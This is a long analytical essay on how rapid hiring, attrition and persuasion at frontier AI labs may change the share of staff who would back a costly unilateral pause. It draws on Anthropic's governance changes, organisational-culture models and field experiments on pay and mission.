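# Workforce growth, hiring and staff attitudes to safety at frontier AI labs

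## Why staff opinion matters to a lab's promise to pause

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general AI models. Several have published promises about how they will handle dangerous models, and some have promised to stop work if the danger exceeds their ability to manage it. Whether a lab keeps that promise may depend partly on its staff, and hiring thousands of people in a few years may change how its workforce views stopping. OpenAI and Anthropic have each grown from a few hundred people to several thousand since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and many of the newer employees sell, support or build products.

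Labs make these promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie the training or release of a model to risk thresholds and safeguards. A threshold might be that a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon, and the matching safeguard might be security good enough to keep thieves from copying the model. Some frameworks include a conditional pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release if the stated risk appears before adequate safeguards exist.

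### Anthropic's pledge and its revision

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels according to how dangerous they could be, with stricter precautions at each level. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a Substack essay, quotes the original policy as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" whenever Anthropic's models gained power faster than the company could build protections against them. The essay compares the policy to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. One longtime critic of Anthropic says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast".

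Anthropic's leadership wrote the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and could rewrite it, as it did with version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safeguards, and on Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of the company's models. Semafor reported that month, in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The 2023 promise depended only on whether the safeguards were adequate for the danger of the models. The 2026 version also takes competitors' positions into account, so it no longer commits the company to pausing when that would hurt it most.

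Stopping has also become far more expensive. Anthropic raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). On 26 October it filed a prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public. Drawing on that filing, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic would still have these commitments if it halted training.

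### Safety, a coordinated slowdown and a costly pause

An employee who supports safety in general, meaning more testing, better security and more research into how models fail, may not support a coordinated slowdown, which binds several labs or countries at once so that no single lab bears the losses alone. A costly pause requires a greater sacrifice, because one lab stops and loses revenue, share value or its lead while its rivals may carry on.

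An engineer at a lab with one rival might trust that rival less than her own employer. She might put the chance of a disaster at 10% if her own lab reaches the next dangerous capability first and at 20% if the rival does. If she thinks the race is even, her overall estimate is 15%. If her lab pauses alone and she thinks this makes the rival 80% likely to get there first, her estimate rises to 18%. If both labs slow down and spend the time on safeguards, she might expect the danger from either to halve, which lowers her estimate to 7.5% with the race still even. Because she wants to reduce the risk of disaster, she would support safety work and a coordinated slowdown but oppose her lab pausing alone.

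Her conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the rival would not follow. If *q* is the chance that it would, the risk after her lab stops alone is 7.5*q* + 18(1 − *q*) per cent, which drops below the original 15% once *q* passes two sevenths, or about 29%. A colleague who agrees with her on every other number but sees an even chance of the rival following should support the pause. The figures are invented, but they show how two people can be equally frightened of AI and still disagree about stopping, because they disagree about what competitors would do. A survey that asks staff how worried they are would get the same answer from both.

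Her financial interests also favor her argument. An employee who holds shares loses more from a costly pause than from a coordinated slowdown, in which the lab keeps its place relative to the others. It is therefore convenient for her to believe that rivals would never follow, and an outsider will find it hard to tell whether she is convinced of this or it just suits her.

Anthropic as a company now takes something close to the engineer's position. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that it will bring in embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the lab, whether or not other labs do. In his reading, it will do the rest of what he calls "pacing the frontier", slowing the advance of the most capable models, only if the whole industry does the same. He also thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic does warn investors that its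 public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* This warning allows for a costly pause but doesn't commit the company to one.

### Refusing, speaking up and leaving

Employees can affect a pause by refusing work, by objecting, by leaving or, at Anthropic since its share sale, by voting.

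A small group of staff holds most of the power to stop a training run by refusing to work on it. A run needs the engineers who keep the computing clusters going and the researchers who notice when something has gone wrong. If enough of them declined to work on a model they thought unsafe, the run would slow or stop, even if the sales department disagreed. A refusal by commercial staff would hurt revenue but wouldn't affect the training.

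It matters whether staff speak up, because a conditional commitment to pause depends on someone running the tests and reporting that a model has reached a threshold or that a safeguard is weaker than planned. Executives may make the decision, but they rely on evidence that staff produce, and a tester finds it easier to report bad news if she expects colleagues to back her. Staff can also take an argument outside the company, as signatories of the Pacing the Frontier letter did.

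A threat to leave can carry real weight when many staff make it together. The clearest case is OpenAI in November 2023, when the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Fortune (2026) recounts that nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board gave way, Altman returned four days after his firing, and the safety-focused directors lost their seats. The reasons for the firing remain contested. Chris Stokel-Walker writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that the board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid", and that an independent review found a breakdown in trust.

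The episode is good evidence that staff can overturn a decision at the top of a lab, but much weaker evidence of what those staff thought about safety. The staff were not deciding whether to pause, and a person might have signed out of loyalty to Altman, anger at the board's methods or fear that the company would collapse. The episode does show that employees' power can work against directors who see themselves as guarding the mission. A single researcher who resigns over safety may draw attention to the issue, but she also leaves the lab with one fewer employee who favors caution.

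### Votes for employees at Anthropic

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026 with five classes of stock, one of which is for employees. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the seven co-founders own together holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. The single Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and are there to help keep Anthropic to its mission. That share lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board. Neither share pays its holder anything. Public investors buy Class A shares, and strategic partners such as Amazon and Google mainly hold non-voting Class N shares.

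Class E stock goes to employees other than the co-founders. It has no economic rights either, and Anthropic states on the cover page of the prospectus that Class E holders may vote "only on certain limited matters". *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes those matters as "specified protections". A month before the filing, Business Standard relayed a report by The Information that the employees' stock would serve as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. One of Mowshowitz's main takeaways from the filing is that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

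That would be a notable addition to the company's public rules. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reviewed the charter in force a few weeks before the filing and found no provision for other shareholders to override the trust. Turning the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. However, loops presumed that the trust's private agreement contained some way for a large majority of shareholders to dissolve the trust.

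If Mowshowitz is right, the founders need employees' support to overrule the trust. If the trust's directors pressed for a costly pause and the founders opposed it, a workforce that wanted the pause could decline to help the founders. If the founders wanted to stop while the trust preferred growth, staff who favoured a pause could help the founders overrule it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a good-governance body than an AI safety body, so it may not always be the cautious party. In either case, employees could not by themselves force a pause on founders who did not want one. The founders' share also lapses if fewer than three of the seven remain in their joint company for 90 days, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and a joint override presumably makes sense only while they are there.

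Hiring affects who holds Class E stock because people receive it as employees. If each of them has an equal vote, a salesperson who joined last month has as much say as a researcher who joined in 2021, and the vote reflects the opinion of the whole workforce. If Anthropic gives more votes to employees with longer service or higher rank, the early staff keep more of their influence as the company grows.

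### Who decides, and who writes the code

One argument against giving staff opinion much weight is that management decides whether to pause. According to Popular AI, control runs from the shareholders down. The trust and the founders elect the directors, the board supervises management, and executives and staff decide how to build, train and release Claude. The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, and NDTV Profit notes that it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. The board does have a safety and risk committee. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard, lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. An employee who wants a pause has to persuade someone in that chain or make it damaging for them to refuse.

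Automation weakens a threat by staff to stop work, because the threat has force in proportion to the work that would stop. Anthropic reported in June 2026, in "When AI builds itself", that by its own count Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Without its 770 people in 2023, OpenAI would have had little left but its name and contracts, whereas a lab whose models write most of the code could keep going for longer with whoever stayed. Anthropic also means to automate more of its work. Mowshowitz describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and he reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

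However, the 80% figure overstates the loss of influence because it counts only code. People still choose what to train, check whether the results make sense and approve releases. An engineer who directs a dozen models may be harder to replace than one who writes all the code herself. Automation therefore probably concentrates influence in a smaller group of technical staff, while most other employees lose some. Automation weakens the Class E vote less, since the vote comes with the job however much of the work a model does.

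### The question

The measure to track is the support share, the fraction of a lab's employees who would back a costly pause by their own lab. Support for safety and for a coordinated slowdown can be high among employees even when the support share is low. Which employees' support matters also depends on how staff might press for a pause. Refusing to do the work depends on the people who run training and testing, a threat to quit depends on those the lab cannot easily replace, and a vote may depend on everyone. The support share for the whole company could fall as commercial staff arrive, even if it stays the same among researchers.

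No published survey appears to have tracked lab employees' views on pausing over time. Researchers therefore have to use less direct evidence to judge how the share of staff who support a pause changes as a lab hires, loses and persuades people, and whether it changes among the staff who could make a pause happen or prevent one.

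## How hiring, leaving and persuasion change the share who would back a pause

The share of a lab's staff who would back a costly pause can change in only a few ways. Supporters can leave, the lab can hire more of them, and people who already work there can change their minds. Over any period, then:

new support share = (supporters who stay + supporters hired + net converts) ÷ new headcount

Supporters who stay are employees who backed a pause at the start of the period and still work at the lab at the end. Net converts are the people who began to support a pause while at the lab, minus those who stopped supporting one. The formula is true by definition, so it holds for every lab, and disagreements are about which numbers to put into it.

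A composition effect is a change in a lab's support share that happens because different people work there, without anyone changing their mind. A period effect comes from an argument or an event, such as a serious accident or a rival's breakthrough, that changes many employees' minds at once. Employees can also change their minds slowly, one at a time, as they settle into a workplace and pick up its habits of thought. The formula counts both of these changes of mind as net converts.

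### An invented lab

A fictional lab has 1,000 staff, 700 of whom would back a costly pause. It hires 4,000 more people, 1,200 of whom (30%) would also back one. Nobody leaves or changes their mind.

The lab now has 1,900 supporters among 5,000 employees, so its support share has fallen from 70% to 38%. The whole drop comes from the change in who works there, even though the number of supporters nearly tripled. To keep half the enlarged workforce in favour, the lab would have needed 2,500 supporters, including 1,800 (45%) of the newcomers.

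Some of these assumptions matter much more than others. Changing them one at a time gives:

| Assumption | Supporters | Headcount | Support share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,900 | 5,000 | 38% |
| 90% of the original staff are supporters, up from 70% | 2,100 | 5,000 | 42% |
| 50% of newcomers are supporters, up from 30% | 2,700 | 5,000 | 54% |
| 10% of newcomers are supporters, down from 30% | 1,100 | 5,000 | 22% |
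| The lab hires 1,000 people instead of 4,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |

After a lab has grown fivefold, its original staff make up only a fifth of the workforce. Raising support for a pause by 20 percentage points among them adds four points to the lab's total, while the same increase among newcomers adds 16. The views of the original staff, who tend to be the employees outsiders have heard of, are therefore a poor guide to opinion across the lab.

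Attrition is selective when people of one opinion leave at a higher rate than others. Suppose that 20% of the original supporters leave and 10% of the other original staff do. The lab loses 140 supporters and 30 others, which leaves 830 people, 560 of them supporters. It then hires 4,170 people to reach 5,000. If 30% of the new hires are again supporters, the lab ends up with 1,811 supporters, or about 36% of its staff.

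That is less than two points below the share if nobody had left. The gap exists mainly because the people who left came from a group with 70% support and their replacements came from a group with 30%. Selective departures explain less of it, since the share would have been 36.6% even if the same 170 people had left in proportion to their numbers.

Selective attrition has a larger effect when it continues for years. Suppose the 5,000-person lab where 38% of staff back a pause stops growing, and every year 20% of supporters and 10% of everyone else leave. The lab replaces them with recruits, 30% of whom back a pause. The share of supporters falls to just under 35% after one year and about 26% after five, and eventually settles near 18%. This is well below the recruits' 30% because supporters in each new intake also leave faster than their colleagues. If everyone left at the same rate, the share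 would gradually fall to 30%.

A period effect can undo part of the fall. In the 38% case, suppose that an accident somewhere in the industry converts a net 500 of the 5,000 employees to backing a pause, or only about one in six of the 3,100 who didn't back one before. Support rises ten points to 48%, which is still 22 points below where the lab began. A reader who saw only the 70% and the 48% might conclude that staff had become less worried, even though more of them had changed their minds in favour of a pause than against it.

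Support among staff who are hard to replace can also move differently from support across the whole lab. Say 300 of the original 1,000 employees run training and safety testing, and 210 of them support a pause. If 500 of the 4,000 newcomers join this group and 80% of them are supporters, the group then has 610 supporters out of 800. Its share rises from 70% to 76%, while the share for the whole lab still falls to 38%. If only 10% of the 500 were supporters, the group's share would drop to about 33%, and the whole lab could still be at 38% if enough of the other newcomers were supporters. An open letter might draw more attention with 1,900 possible signatures than with 700, but a staff vote for a pause that would have passed before would now fail. Whether a training run could continue over staff objections would depend mostly on the 800 people who run training and safety testing.

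### Who applies, who gets in and who stays

The invented lab's newcomers are much less supportive than its original staff. In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider gave a reason to expect newcomers to resemble existing staff. He argued that organisations take their character from the people in them, through a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to places that seem to suit them, employers choose applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. Over time the staff should become more alike. The founders have a lasting influence because they begin the cycle. AURA Lab's *Attraction Selection Attrition Framework*, a university page on the theory, also applies it to online communities, where members who don't feel welcome stop logging in.

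If the cycle worked on attitudes to pausing, about 70% of newcomers to the invented lab would support a pause, and the composition effect would nearly vanish. This requires that enough such people exist and apply, which becomes harder as the lab hires thousands, and that fit depends on views about pausing. Applicants and interviewers might care far more about ambition or a taste for hard technical problems, in which case the cycle would produce employees who share those traits but disagree about pausing. The founders of a frontier lab have also already decided that building dangerous technology can be justified, so a lab that reproduced their outlook could have many worried employees but few who would halt the work.

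An early test gave the theory only weak support. In *Do People Make the Place?*, Bretz, Ash and Dreher gave subjects job offers from two organisations and asked them to accept the more attractive one. Those who chose one organisation differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement, but not in any other need the researchers measured. This suggests that an employer's character may sort applicants on a few traits but not on others. The experiment tested only attraction, so it doesn't show how much selection and attrition change the mix afterwards.

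Schneider's cycle leaves out pay. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, make pay central to an economic model of people who care about their employer's mission. In the model, one employer hires one worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker's effort, *e*, is the probability of success, and it lowers her payoff by *e*²/2. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus, *b*, if the project succeeds. A worker who shares the mission also gets satisfaction worth θ from success, so her best choice of effort is *e* = *b* + θ. The employer can therefore get the same effort from her with a smaller bonus than a worker who doesn't share the mission would need.

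The bonus *b* that a worker will accept depends on what she could earn elsewhere and how much she cares about the mission, θ. If an outside offer is worth *u* to her and the fixed wage is zero, she stays only if *b* is at least √(2*u*) − θ. Suppose *u* is 0.18. A worker who doesn't care about the mission needs a bonus of 0.6, while a believer with θ = 0.2 accepts 0.4. An employer that values success at 0.5 would lose money on the indifferent worker but could profitably employ the believer. If success becomes worth 0.7 to the employer, it can profitably employ either.

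This gives one reason for a lab's workforce to change as the lab gets rich. A small lab with little revenue can mostly hire only people who accept less money because they care about its mission. Once its products sell, it can also hire people who are there for the pay. In the model, the lab would still hire motivated workers first because they accept less pay, but Besley and Ghatak assume exactly as many motivated workers as mission-driven employers, with one worker each. A lab that wants 4,000 people may run out of motivated applicants. Besley and Ghatak also assume that everyone can see who is motivated, whereas an applicant to a lab can claim to be.

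When profit-seeking firms become more productive, they make better offers, and a mission-driven employer must raise its own incentive pay to keep its workers. At a lab, incentive pay is mostly shares, which lose value in a costly pause. A lab could therefore keep all the employees who believe in its mission and still give each of them a bigger financial reason to oppose a pause.

In the model, however, a motivated worker gets satisfaction only when the project succeeds. If she joined to build the best model in the world, a pause counts as failure, so her motivation gives her a reason to oppose it. But a well-timed pause might be part of success for someone who joined to get humanity safely through the arrival of powerful AI. A survey question about commitment to the mission couldn't distinguish between these two employees.

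In Besley and Ghatak's model, when an organisation moves away from the mission that attracted its staff, workers who hadn't expected the change lose motivation, and motivated people become harder to recruit. That would be a reason to have a board of trustees protect the mission and to put a dedicated believer in charge. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust serves roughly this purpose. But staff who share a mission are also harder to redirect, whether they joined to work cautiously and are told to race or joined to race and are told to stop. The model therefore gives no reason to expect a workforce that shares a mission to be cautious.

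### Culture in a lab that grows fast

These accounts assume that people's opinions don't change after they join. J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll, who study organisations, published a model in 1991 in which opinions can change, and developed it in a later book, *Culture and Demography in Organizations*. In the model, hiring brings in people who fit the culture to varying degrees, socialisation changes how well they fit after they arrive, and turnover removes people. Harrison and Carroll simulate this on a computer to see how a culture fares when an organisation grows, shrinks or merges with another.

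In this set-up, rapid growth does not necessarily ruin a culture. Growth lowers the average fit at first if newcomers fit less well than existing staff. But it also raises the share of recent hires, and if they are easier to influence than veterans, the workforce as a whole may become easier to influence. Turnover can help for the same reason when the people who leave are those who have not taken on the culture. The outcome depends on how quickly newcomers take on the culture compared with how quickly more of them arrive.

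In the invented lab, about one in five of the 2,800 newcomers who don't back a pause, or 600 people, would have to change their minds through socialisation to restore a 50% share. That might be easy if the lab grew by 50% a year for four years, with two existing staff for each newcomer. If it hired all 4,000 in a single year, there would be four newcomers for each existing staff member, and many newcomers would learn how the lab works from each other.

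Socialisation also works in both directions. Carroll and Harrison's *The dynamics of cultural influence networks* models an organisation in which every member influences every other. Suppose each employee's support for a pause is scored from 0 to 100, with the 1,000 veterans averaging 70 and the 4,000 newcomers averaging 30. If everyone has equal influence and their views gradually converge, they settle at 38, the average they started with. Mixing makes the lab more uniform but no more willing to pause. For the lab to settle at 50, each veteran must have four times the influence of a newcomer. Veterans might manage that if they run the teams, write the onboarding material and can influence the chief executive. With less influence than that, the newcomers would change the veterans more than the veterans changed them.

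In Carroll and Harrison's simulation, the strength of each tie also changes with how similar the two people are. A salesperson and a safety researcher who start with very different views may come to influence each other less. A lab could then split into departments with their own views, and the company-wide average would match the views of few employees.

Cordes, Richerson and Schwesinger are more pessimistic about growth. In their model, a cooperative culture helps a firm compete in a fast-changing industry, but cooperation deteriorates rapidly once the firm passes a critical size, which depends on how its members learn from one another and on the limits of human attention and memory. On this account, growing slowly doesn't avoid the problem, because a lab's size matters as well as its pace of growth. Cooperation is different from concern about AI, though, so a lab whose staff no longer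 cooperate well might keep all its supporters of a pause, but they might be unable to organise.

Van den Steen (2010), in *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*, expects shared beliefs to be strongest in older and more successful firms whose employees make important decisions and whose manager has strong beliefs. He derives this from three processes: firms screen for people who agree with their manager, people choose to join managers they agree with, and staff who work on the same things see the same results and draw similar conclusions. The manager decides what staff work on and so what they learn about. Shared beliefs should be strongest among the more important employees, because the manager has most to lose if they decide things differently from how the manager would. The culture can persist despite turnover.

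In a lab, this suggests the composition effect will be largest in support and sales and smallest among the people who run training. But the belief those people share is the manager's. If the chief executive is convinced that rivals would never follow a pause, screening and self-sorting will bring in technical staff who agree, and joint learning won't correct them, because a lab that never pauses never finds out what its rivals would do. Van den Steen predicts that the staff who could make a pause happen will hold a strong common view, which could be against pausing.

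He also suggests that good performance may produce a strong culture, rather than the other way around as is usually assumed. If all the employees of a prosperous lab speak warmly of its mission, that is therefore weak evidence that the mission made the lab prosper. It is also weak evidence that they would accept a serious loss for the mission.

### When the doubters leave

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and rationality, proposes in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007) that a group may become more fervent when its least convinced members leave, even if no individual does. His example is cults that sometimes become more fervent after a failed prophecy. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with one's actions. Members who have given away all their property can't bear to think they were wrong, so they believe harder. In Yudkowsky's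 account, the least convinced members leave first after the shock, so the average belief among the rest is stronger, just as a gas cools when its fastest atoms escape. Those who stay may then become more convinced because they hear fewer objections and encourage one another.

Yudkowsky illustrates evaporative cooling with the followers of Ayn Rand. After her affair with Nathaniel Branden became known, a large part of her movement left with Branden. Those who stayed were the people who believed in her most, and perhaps some undecided members who from then on heard only one side. These stories are thin evidence. Yudkowsky reports the later fanaticism of Rand's side as hearsay. A commenter on his post quotes a 2011 Slate article by Vaughan Bell, which says that most groups in later studies of failed prophecies made only minor adjustments to their beliefs, and that none set out zealously to win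 new members. If groups seldom become more fervent after such a shock, either explanation has less to account for. The idea may be older than the post, since a commenter on *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs current example* credits it to a book by Russell Hardin.

At a lab, the equivalent shock might be the loss of a promise to pause. If the lab was founded on the belief that careful people should build powerful AI before careless people do, the employees who doubt this most are probably those who most want to stop. When they leave, their colleagues no longer hear the case for stopping from someone they trust. In the invented lab before its expansion, the departures described above cut support among the original staff from 70% to 67%. If a tenth of the 560 remaining supporters then lost their conviction because fewer colleagues shared it, support would drop to 61%, and most of the total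 fall would come from people who stayed.

Departures could also raise the share who would back a pause. A lab that slowed down would frustrate employees who wanted to build quickly, and if they left for a faster rival, the share would rise at the lab they left, while the rival would gain more staff who favored speed.

Rapid hiring works against evaporative cooling in one respect. Yudkowsky's groups lost their moderates and didn't replace them, whereas a growing lab takes in thousands of people who may have no strong views about AI risk. Such a lab is unlikely to end up with only zealots. Under his theory and Schneider's, a workforce should grow more alike, but fast growth on the invented lab's numbers mixes people with quite different views. Both could happen in the same company, with a small and increasingly uniform research group inside a large and varied organisation.

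### Getting used to the work

Joining a lab might make people either more or less worried about catastrophe. A new engineer who had never thought about it may hear senior researchers discuss it at lunch, read the safety framework, watch a model do something alarming in a test, and conclude that the founders were right to worry. Someone who arrived frightened may spend her days in meetings and debugging, see nothing terrible happen, find her colleagues sensible, and come to feel that the danger is remote.

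Some of the change in employees' views is learning. An employee who sees her lab test its models carefully has good reason to lower her estimate of the danger, and one who sees the tests skipped has reason to raise it. Some of it may be motivated reasoning, the habit of finding arguments for the conclusion one prefers. Yudkowsky's account of cognitive dissonance fits an employee who has moved to San Francisco, turned down other careers and accepted valuable shares, all of which are hard to undo. Believing that her work endangers everyone would be painful, and she can relieve the pain by deciding that the danger is smaller, that her lab is the careful one, or that the work would happen anyway. She needn't be dishonest, because the new belief feels to her like something she learned on the job.

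Employees' beliefs and values can change separately. Besley and Persson, in *Joint Dynamics of Organizational Culture, Design, and Performance*, model culture as values that people have made their own, and object that economists usually treat it only as beliefs. An employee who stops backing a pause because she now expects rivals to carry on has changed only a belief, like the engineer who opposed a unilateral pause. Another might hold the same beliefs as when he joined but care more about his company's success. If they learned that a rival had agreed to stop, the first employee could immediately back a pause again, but the second might not.

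Conversation among colleagues can strengthen whatever view already dominates. *Extremism and Social Learning* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2007) discusses group polarisation, the tendency of people who deliberate together to end up with more extreme versions of the views they started with. Discussions at the invented lab might push people further towards a pause at 70% support and away from one at 38%, so hiring could change the direction of persuasion as well as the starting point. The effect depends on the balance of views among the people who talk to each other, so a safety team could grow more convinced that the lab should pause while the sales team grew more convinced that it shouldn't.

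What employees say in open letters and all-hands meetings reflects workplace norms as well as their own opinions, so it may also differ from what they think. *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?* (Li and Van den Steen, 2019) analyses how an organisation's norms can drift away from its members' beliefs and values when people enforce norms they privately disagree with. It finds such norms more likely in attractive organisations, such as frontier labs. If employees are expected to express concern about AI, recruits may learn to do so long before they would give up money for it. If they are expected to be loyal, those who would welcome a pause may keep quiet, and each may think she is the only one.

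It is hard to separate all this from sorting. Klein (2007), in *Formation of Beliefs About Markets*, asks whether living in Berkeley turns people to the left or whether people on the left move to Berkeley. He cites a study by Rafael Di Tella, Sebastian Galiani and Ernesto Schargrodsky of squatters in Argentina, some of whom received legal title to their land for reasons unrelated to their own characteristics. Those who became owners reported beliefs more favourable to markets than neighbours who didn't. Ownership seems to have changed their beliefs, which is a reason to suspect that employees' shares affect their views on pausing, though land in Buenos Aires is very different from stock in an AI company.

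Because people aren't assigned to frontier labs at random, a single survey of staff wouldn't show whether hiring, leaving or persuasion had changed the share who would back a pause. Suppose that 60% of a lab's veterans and 30% of its newcomers said they would back one. The lab might once have recruited more cautious people, years of working there might have made people more cautious, or the veterans who disliked caution might have left. To find out which, researchers would have to ask the same employees again a few years later and also track down those who had left.

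## Field experiments on pay, mission and who applies for a job

Researchers can't assign people to frontier labs at random, but an employer can randomise what it offers in job adverts. If it advertises the same job at different wages in similar towns, the wage should explain any systematic difference between the applicants. Economists call this a field experiment because it takes place in ordinary life, with people who want the job. Nobody appears to have published one from an AI lab. The closest evidence comes from health and community work in Mexico, Uganda and Zambia, and from firms that advertised good causes. These experiments test the assumption in theories of sorting that an offer changes who applies.

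### Whether higher pay puts off mission-minded applicants

In 2011 the Mexican government set out to hire 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. The agents would find out what public services people lacked and report to the federal government. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi studied the recruitment drive, which covered 106 towns and villages, in *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013). The job paid 5,000 pesos a month (about $500 at the time) in 65 randomly chosen places and 3,750 pesos in the other 41.

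The 2,254 people who turned up sat a three-hour exam. It included a 12-question reasoning test and a standard questionnaire on public service motivation, in which applicants agreed or disagreed with statements on topics such as compassion, civic duty and self-sacrifice. Applicants at the higher wage had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their last job and scored half a point higher on the reasoning test. They also scored roughly an eighth of a standard deviation higher on public service motivation. The higher wage drew 26% more applicants per site, though a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

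The gain in motivation is only marginally significant once Dal Bó and colleagues adjust for the number of outcomes they tested, and their other measures of helpfulness are mixed. Applicants at the higher wage were about as likely as those at the lower wage to have volunteered in the past year, and slightly more generous in a hypothetical game about sharing money. But the proportion who had done charity work fell by almost ten percentage points, from about 60%. The experiment gives good evidence that raising pay by a third did no great harm to motivation, but only weak evidence that it helped.

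In Uganda, advertising higher pay for a community health job made women with strong concern for others less likely to apply. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, varied the earnings that the development organisation BRAC advertised for community health promoters, who combined health work with selling (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020, *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*). One part of the experiment measured how advertised earnings changed what 6,845 women thought of the job, and another tracked which of 4,863 potential applicants applied. According to a summary of *Financial Incentives as Signals*, higher earnings attracted 36% more applicants but also made women think that the job did less for the community. Deserranno found that the most socially motivated recruits stayed longer and performed better, so BRAC filled more posts but lost some of its best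 candidates.

One reason for the difference may be what applicants already knew. J-PAL, a research centre that runs and summarises randomised trials, notes that the Ugandan women had limited information about the job. They had to guess what it involved, and high earnings suggested a sales job. Mexican applicants had less need to guess, since a government post in a poor municipality looks like public service at either wage.

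Another reason may be that people who care more about public service have better alternatives. In the model that Dal Bó and colleagues use, a person takes a public job if the wage plus the satisfaction she gets from public service is at least what she could earn elsewhere. If satisfaction is unrelated to earning power, a higher wage attracts people who care less, and average motivation falls. Suppose instead that each person could earn twice what her satisfaction is worth, so that people who care more also earn more elsewhere. At a wage of 3, only people with satisfaction of 3 or less apply. Raising the wage to 4 brings in people with satisfaction between 3 and 4, who care more than everyone who applied before.

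Higher pay could therefore raise or lower the share of a lab's staff who worry about AI, depending on whom the lab could not previously afford. If rivals and universities compete for the researchers most worried about AI, a lab that pays modestly will miss many of them. If worry is no more common among people with good offers, raising pay mostly adds people who came for the pay. Pay can also affect how applicants see a lab, though mainly those who know little about it. Someone who has followed the lab for years learns little from its salaries, but a salesperson who knows it only as a fast-growing software company may take high pay as confirmation of that impression.

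### What the employer's own choices do

A change in who applies does not always change who is hired. In 2010 Zambia's government created a new civil-service post, the community health assistant, and planned to place two in each of 167 rural communities. Ashraf and colleagues randomised the recruitment posters across 48 districts. In half the districts the poster read, "Want to serve your community?" In the other half it read, "gain skills and boost your career!" and mentioned that an assistant could go on to become a nurse or clinical officer. Neither poster mentioned pay, so the experiment tested the effect of career prospects rather than wages.

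Among the 1,585 interviewed applicants in the researchers' data, those who had seen the career poster had better exam results and more ambition. They scored lower on prosociality, or concern for others, averaging 2.34 against 2.51 for those who had seen the community poster. The researchers measured prosociality by asking whether applicants expected to stay in the community and how far they saw its interests as their own. The gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation, but with only 48 districts it could be chance (p = 0.24). In an earlier version of the paper, *Do-gooders and go-getters* (2014), Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee reported that career appeals had not displaced concern for others. In the published version, the researchers conclude that career appeals attract less prosocial applicants, which is a stronger claim than this comparison alone supports.

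Among the people the local selection panels chose, the gap disappeared, with both groups averaging 2.55. When Ashraf and colleagues simulated panels drawing names at random, the career group typically averaged less, at 2.46 against 2.54. The panels closed the gap mostly by choosing talented people, who were just as prosocial under either poster. The paper's explanation is that a very able Zambian could do better in private work, so one who applies for a modestly paid health post must care about it. Among weaker applicants, who had less to give up, the career poster drew in people who cared less, but the panels rarely hired them.

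Mexico's programme had no such filter. It excluded applicants with the lowest reasoning scores and then made offers at random within broad groups, so any effect the wage had on applicants' motivation carried over to the people who received offers.

Those hired through the career poster made 94 more household visits each over 18 months, 29% above the other group's average of about 319. The proportion of underweight young children in their districts was also about a quarter lower. The government had given all recruits the same information about careers and trained them together for a year, so Ashraf and colleagues attribute the difference to who was hired rather than to what they were promised. An employer might reasonably prefer the ambitious recruits for a job it wants done, but these results are little evidence of how they would behave if the mission required the employer to stop.

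The Zambian result depends on selective hiring. The panels picked about one in five of the people they interviewed, and differences in concern for others appeared among lower-ranked applicants, although those estimates are imprecise. A lab that hires several thousand people quickly may accept more lower-ranked applicants, especially for jobs in which it competes on hiring speed. If the same pattern held, the lab would still hire mission-minded staff for research posts with hundreds of applicants, but not for sales and support.

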